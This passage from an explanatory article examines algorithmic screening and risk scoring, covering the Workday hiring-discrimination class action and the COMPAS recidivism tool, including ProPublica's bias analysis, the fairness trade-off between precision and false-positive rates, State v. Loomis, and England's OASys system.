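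**Workday's November reply.** On November 10, Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. The table compares the plaintiffs' arguments, as Duane Morris described them, with Workday's, as summarised by Bot Mutiny:

| Plaintiffs' argument | Workday's reply |
|---|---|
| Workday applied the same screening system for all its customers | Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether and how to use them |
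| Rejections of Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from the expected rate, and those of women more than 15 | The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the outcomes and did not analyse age |
| Rapid rejections at night and at weekends suggest that software made the decisions | Recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject |
| Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the people in the age collective | There is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of them |

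The 18 standard deviations, if correct, would practically rule out chance, but in a case this large they could result from a small gap in rejection rates. People submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 alone, according to testimony the plaintiffs cite. The plaintiffs' statistics also can't separate the AI's effect from that of employers' choices or differences in applicants' qualifications. Rapid rejections are also ambiguous, because an employer's simple rule, such as requiring a licence, can reject someone instantly without any AI.

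One of Workday's arguments is also weak. It points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But customers made only about one job offer for every 13 applications in 2024, so most applicants would report rejections from both groups even if the AI made rejection more likely. A better test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants at the same employer before and after it switched on a feature. For the age claim, that test would require applicants' ages, which Workday says are not in the records produced in the case.

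Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Her decision will determine whether applicants can pursue their claims as a group. Hoff (2026) reported in Law360 that the plaintiffs argue the case is too costly and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic. If Lin agrees with Workday that each employer and job must be examined separately, few applicants may be able to afford the experts needed to find out what the software did.

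## Sentencing and bail scores

US courts, prisons and parole boards use risk scores to help decide whom to release and how closely to supervise them. The best-known tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe, now called equivant, created in 1998. COMPAS resembles the loan scorecard, according to its published description, and is not a neural network. The main reason outsiders can't read its rules is that the company keeps the weights secret.

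### What COMPAS takes in and returns

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, which staff fill in from criminal records and the defendant's answers. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives as examples whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. The software combines related answers into scales, such as "history of violence".

Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum:

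violent risk = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide doesn't give the weights, but one of its examples shows how much age matters. A man of 51 who was first arrested at 33 has a worse history of violence than nine in ten offenders, yet he scores only 3 out of 10 for violent risk. If he were 25 and had been first arrested at 16, he would score 8.

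Critics often describe COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant put the number at six and explained that most of the questions measure needs, such as help with finding work. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) counted up to 26 questions behind the violence score. The two lower figures are compatible if most of the six inputs are scales that each combine several answers.

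The final score, from 1 to 10, is a rank within a comparison group, not a probability. A score of 4 means that about 30% of the group look less risky than the person scored and about 60% look more risky. Each agency chooses the comparison group from eight options, such as men on probation or women in jail, so the same answers can produce different scores at different agencies. If the comparison group were unusually violent, a dangerous person could get a low score.

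The studies listed in the guide, several of them by Northpointe's own researchers, reported AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74.

### What the records leave out

Northpointe built the general score to predict a new offence within two years, but researchers usually have to count arrests instead. Rearrest is a weak proxy label for reoffending because police never solve many crimes and sometimes arrest innocent people. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 released defendants, 400 of whom commit another crime. Police catch half of these offenders in the district they patrol heavily and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are 20% and 10%, so an accurate model of rearrest would rate people in the first district as twice as risky.

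Very different offences also count equally as rearrests. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) found that the general COMPAS score substantially overestimated rearrest for some people convicted under the state's traffic law. DCJS warned staff that the score doesn't predict any specific type of offence.

The records have selective labels too, since a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime in the community. Northpointe developed its pretrial release scale from 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had been released, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). Most of them were under supervision. A judge who relied on the score to release someone without supervision would be making the same mistake as a doctor who sent an asthmatic home because asthmatics did well in intensive care.

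Selection could also explain why the violence score ignores the current charge. Northpointe's guide justifies this by reporting that a current violent offence did not help to predict future violence, although past ones did. The company developed the score partly on people on probation. If judges gave probation to violent offenders only when something unrecorded counted in their favour, the current offence would look harmless, as low grades did in the college example. Northpointe suggests that staff might consider the current offence when setting a supervision level.

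### Testing a bail model on people judges jailed

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to deal with selective labels in bail decisions. They trained boosted trees on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to predict which defendants would miss a court date if released. They had to compare the model with judges without knowing how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

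Their main solution was to use the differences between strict and lenient judges. Suppose two judges receive similar defendants because the court assigns cases more or less at random. Out of every 100 defendants, the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researchers use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten missed court, 12 of the remaining 80 did. Jailing those ten as well would mean jailing as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer missed court dates. The comparison uses only known outcomes because the lenient judge released everyone who would be released under the model.

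The model did better than the stricter judges on this test. The study's headline figures come from a broader simulation in which the model could also release people whom judges had jailed. In that simulation, the model cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. The researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded features, much as some lenders do in reject inference. The test with strict and lenient judges supports the direction of the simulation's result but not its exact size.

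The researchers also found that judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. They reported that a model could reduce crime and racial disparities at the same time. That projection assumes the model makes the decisions, but in practice judges can ignore it.

### ProPublica's error rates

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used the scores for pretrial release. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 7,214 defendants, counting anyone with a medium or high score (5 or above) as higher-risk:

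| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all defendants rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate: share labelled higher-risk among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share labelled low-risk among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share rearrested among those labelled higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as similar White defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. Northpointe replied that the score was equally accurate for both groups, because defendants labelled higher-risk were rearrested at about the same rate in each. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also argued that ProPublica had failed to show racial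 bias in the tool.

Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as higher-risk inflated the false-positive rates. Counting them did raise the rates, but the gap between the groups remained when ProPublica counted only high scores. Black defendants were then three times as likely as White defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* wrongly concluded that a White defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. It based this on the finding that a higher-risk label multiplied the odds of rearrest by 2.23 for White defendants, compared with 1.61 for Black defendants. But White defendants started from lower odds, so their rate in the table was still lower, at 59% compared with 63%.

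ProPublica also made an error in assembling its records that inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). Correcting it hardly changed the false-positive and miss rates, so the main finding still held. But if those two rates stay the same, the correction lowers precision for all defendants from 61% to about 52%, which means nearly half of the people labelled higher-risk were not rearrested.

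### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe measured COMPAS's precision, the share of people labelled higher-risk who were rearrested, while ProPublica measured its false-positive rate, the share of people not rearrested who had been labelled higher-risk. If two groups have different rearrest rates, a tool that is equally precise for both will usually have different false-positive rates.

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people:

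| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders labelled higher-risk (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Other people labelled higher-risk | 217 | 173 |
| False-positive rate | 217/500 = 0.43 | 173/600 = 0.29 |

The third row follows from the precision. If 60% of the people labelled higher-risk reoffend, there must be two wrongly labelled people for every three reoffenders. The general formula is:

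false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The first term is the odds of reoffending, which are 1 in the first group and 0.67 in the second. If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, the false-positive rate must be about 1.5 times as high in the first group as in the second, unless the tool makes no false positives.

A developer could equalise the false-positive rates by letting something else differ. In the example, keeping precision at 0.6 and raising the second group's false-positive rate to 0.43 would require a miss rate of 0.025 in that group. COMPAS could not identify reoffenders nearly that well. A court could instead set a different threshold for each race, but then it would treat people with the same score differently because of their race.

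The formula shows that unequal error rates don't prove that the developer did anything wrong, but it takes the base rates as given, so it doesn't show that the scores are fair. If police arrest a larger share of Black offenders than of White ones, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and scores with equal precision for rearrest would have unequal precision for crime. Broward County's arrest records can't show how large that part is.

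### Attempts to match or reconstruct the score

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted rearrest better than ordinary people. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants. The participants were correct 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS's accuracy with a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions.

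equivant, the company behind COMPAS, objected that the two-input formula was probably developed and tested on the same sample. A formula with so few inputs can't memorise much of a dataset with thousands of records, so this is unlikely to have inflated its accuracy much. The company's request for a test on outside data was more reasonable. equivant also took the result as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why courts need a secret formula when a public one can do the same job.

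How algorithms compared with people depended on the experiment's set-up. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants didn't learn after each case whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such quick feedback.

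In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out the formula. They assumed that each input adds to the score separately and that only the two age terms can lower it. The lowest score at any age should then belong to people with no criminal history and the least risky answers, so comparing the lowest scores at different ages would isolate the effect of age.

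These lowest scores fell on a curve, not on the straight line they would follow if the formula in Northpointe's guide were literally correct. The team estimates that the violence score drops by about 0.58 between the ages of 20 and 25 but by only 0.13 between 50 and 55. Under the guide's cut-offs, a difference of 0.58 can separate a score of 4, labelled low, from a 6, labelled medium.

Northpointe replied that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken an informal description for a complete technical one, and that a guide for practitioners should not have to discuss how variables are transformed. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation, which other readers would also take literally. Northpointe's reply suggests that Rudin's team was right about the curve.

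The team was less successful with criminal history. After they subtracted the effect of age, past charges explained surprisingly little of the remaining score. Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges, and the pattern became somewhat clearer when the team used arrests. Their first result was therefore partly due to using the wrong data, a mistake that a published formula would have prevented.

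Rudin and colleagues also disputed ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White ones to get a higher score, after accounting for age, criminal history and later arrests. They argued that ProPublica had wrongly assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published regression in fact used three age bands, but these are also crude, since they treat a 26-year-old the same as a 44-year-old. When Rudin's team modelled the part of the general score that age didn't explain, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506 in their most accurate model.

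This is some evidence that COMPAS depends little on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. It is not proof, because the team didn't have the answers about education, work or drug use. It also doesn't change the error rates in ProPublica's table. The team found that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by that measure.

### The wrong answer on Glenn Rodríguez's form

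A New York parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole after seeing a COMPAS score based on an incorrect answer. Rudin and colleagues recount that he noticed the mistake only after the decision. He could point to the wrong answer but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because he didn't know how COMPAS weighted its inputs.

With a public scorecard, Rodríguez could have recalculated his score himself. Even without knowing the formula, he could have learned the new score if somebody had corrected the answer and rerun the software. Northpointe says every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring process. If so, the secrecy mainly affected Rodríguez, who had the strongest reason to check the score.

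Publishing a formula doesn't prevent data entry errors. In California, staff using a simple, transparent score entered a man's criminal history incorrectly, and he murdered a bystander after his release. But a reader who knows the formula can notice when a score doesn't fit the record. Rudin's team found several people in Broward County who had the lowest possible score despite long or serious records, including one whose history included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. The team suspected that inputs were missing or incorrect but couldn't confirm it.

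### What *State v. Loomis* allowed and required

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy of COMPAS. Police had arrested him in 2013 for driving a car used in a shooting, and he pleaded guilty to eluding an officer. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he couldn't examine how the software had produced the scores. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

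The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. It held that considering a COMPAS score "does not violate a defendant's right to due process" if the judge uses it properly (quoted in equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments*). The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers on his form, though not the weights, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

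Under the ruling, a Wisconsin judge may use a score to help decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and on what terms. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a judge who decides that an offender can't be supervised safely will usually send him to prison.

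The court also required the report that judges receive before sentencing to warn them that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had raised the question of whether it overrates the risk of minority offenders

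These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but no way to correct it. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, noted the irony that the court relied on judges' discretion even though judges understand the calculation no better than the defence does.

The wrong answer in Rodríguez's case shows another weakness in the court's reasoning. Checking the answers helps a defendant only if he can also show that an error mattered.

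### How judges use the scores

Judges respond to risk scores, but often less than supporters of these tools expect. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky after the state required judges to consider a pretrial risk score. Bail decisions changed significantly at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

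Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia judges' use of risk scores in sentencing in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. This was not necessarily an error, because many judges consider young people less blameworthy. Counting every such departure from the score as a mistake would overstate how much a model could improve sentencing.

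*Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (2024), an analysis of Broward County by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, found that using COMPAS lowered confinement for every racial group but widened the gaps between them. For example, if confinement fell from 40% to 30% for White defendants and from 50% to 45% for Black defendants, the gap would grow from 10 to 15 percentage points.

Human review has dangers besides automation bias. In its guide, Northpointe expects staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases and encourages them to record their reasons. An agency could use these records to check whether overrides improve decisions, provided it also learned how the people scored later behaved.

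### Current practice in the United States and England and Wales

US agencies still use COMPAS at several stages, including some for which there is little evidence that it works. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a New Mexico jail, examined the use of COMPAS for managing people in custody. Most earlier studies had tested whether it predicts reoffending after release, which is a different outcome from misconduct in jail. According to Rudin and colleagues, Broward County also used the wrong COMPAS score for pretrial release decisions, relying on one meant for parole.

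The secrecy may be easing. Rudin's team reported in 2020 that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect the company's commercial interests without hiding the formula.

England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which the prison and probation services introduced in the early 2000s. A trained assessor, often a probation officer, enters judgements about a person's circumstances and behaviour through drop-down menus. The results include an estimate of how likely the person is to be reconvicted and an assessment of the risk of serious harm. Staff use the results to plan sentences, choose courses and prepare for parole reviews.

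Many of the inputs are an assessor's opinions, so two officers could give the same person different scores, and publishing a formula would not show which officer was right. Ideally, staff review each assessment at least every 16 weeks, but the interval varies. A mistaken judgement could therefore affect several decisions before anyone reconsiders it.

The campaign group Statewatch reported in April 2025 that the Ministry of Justice was using OASys to profile more than 1,300 people a day. The ministry has been developing a replacement called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's limits on solely automated decisions, but this probably matters little for OASys, because officers, judges and parole boards make the decisions that its scores inform.
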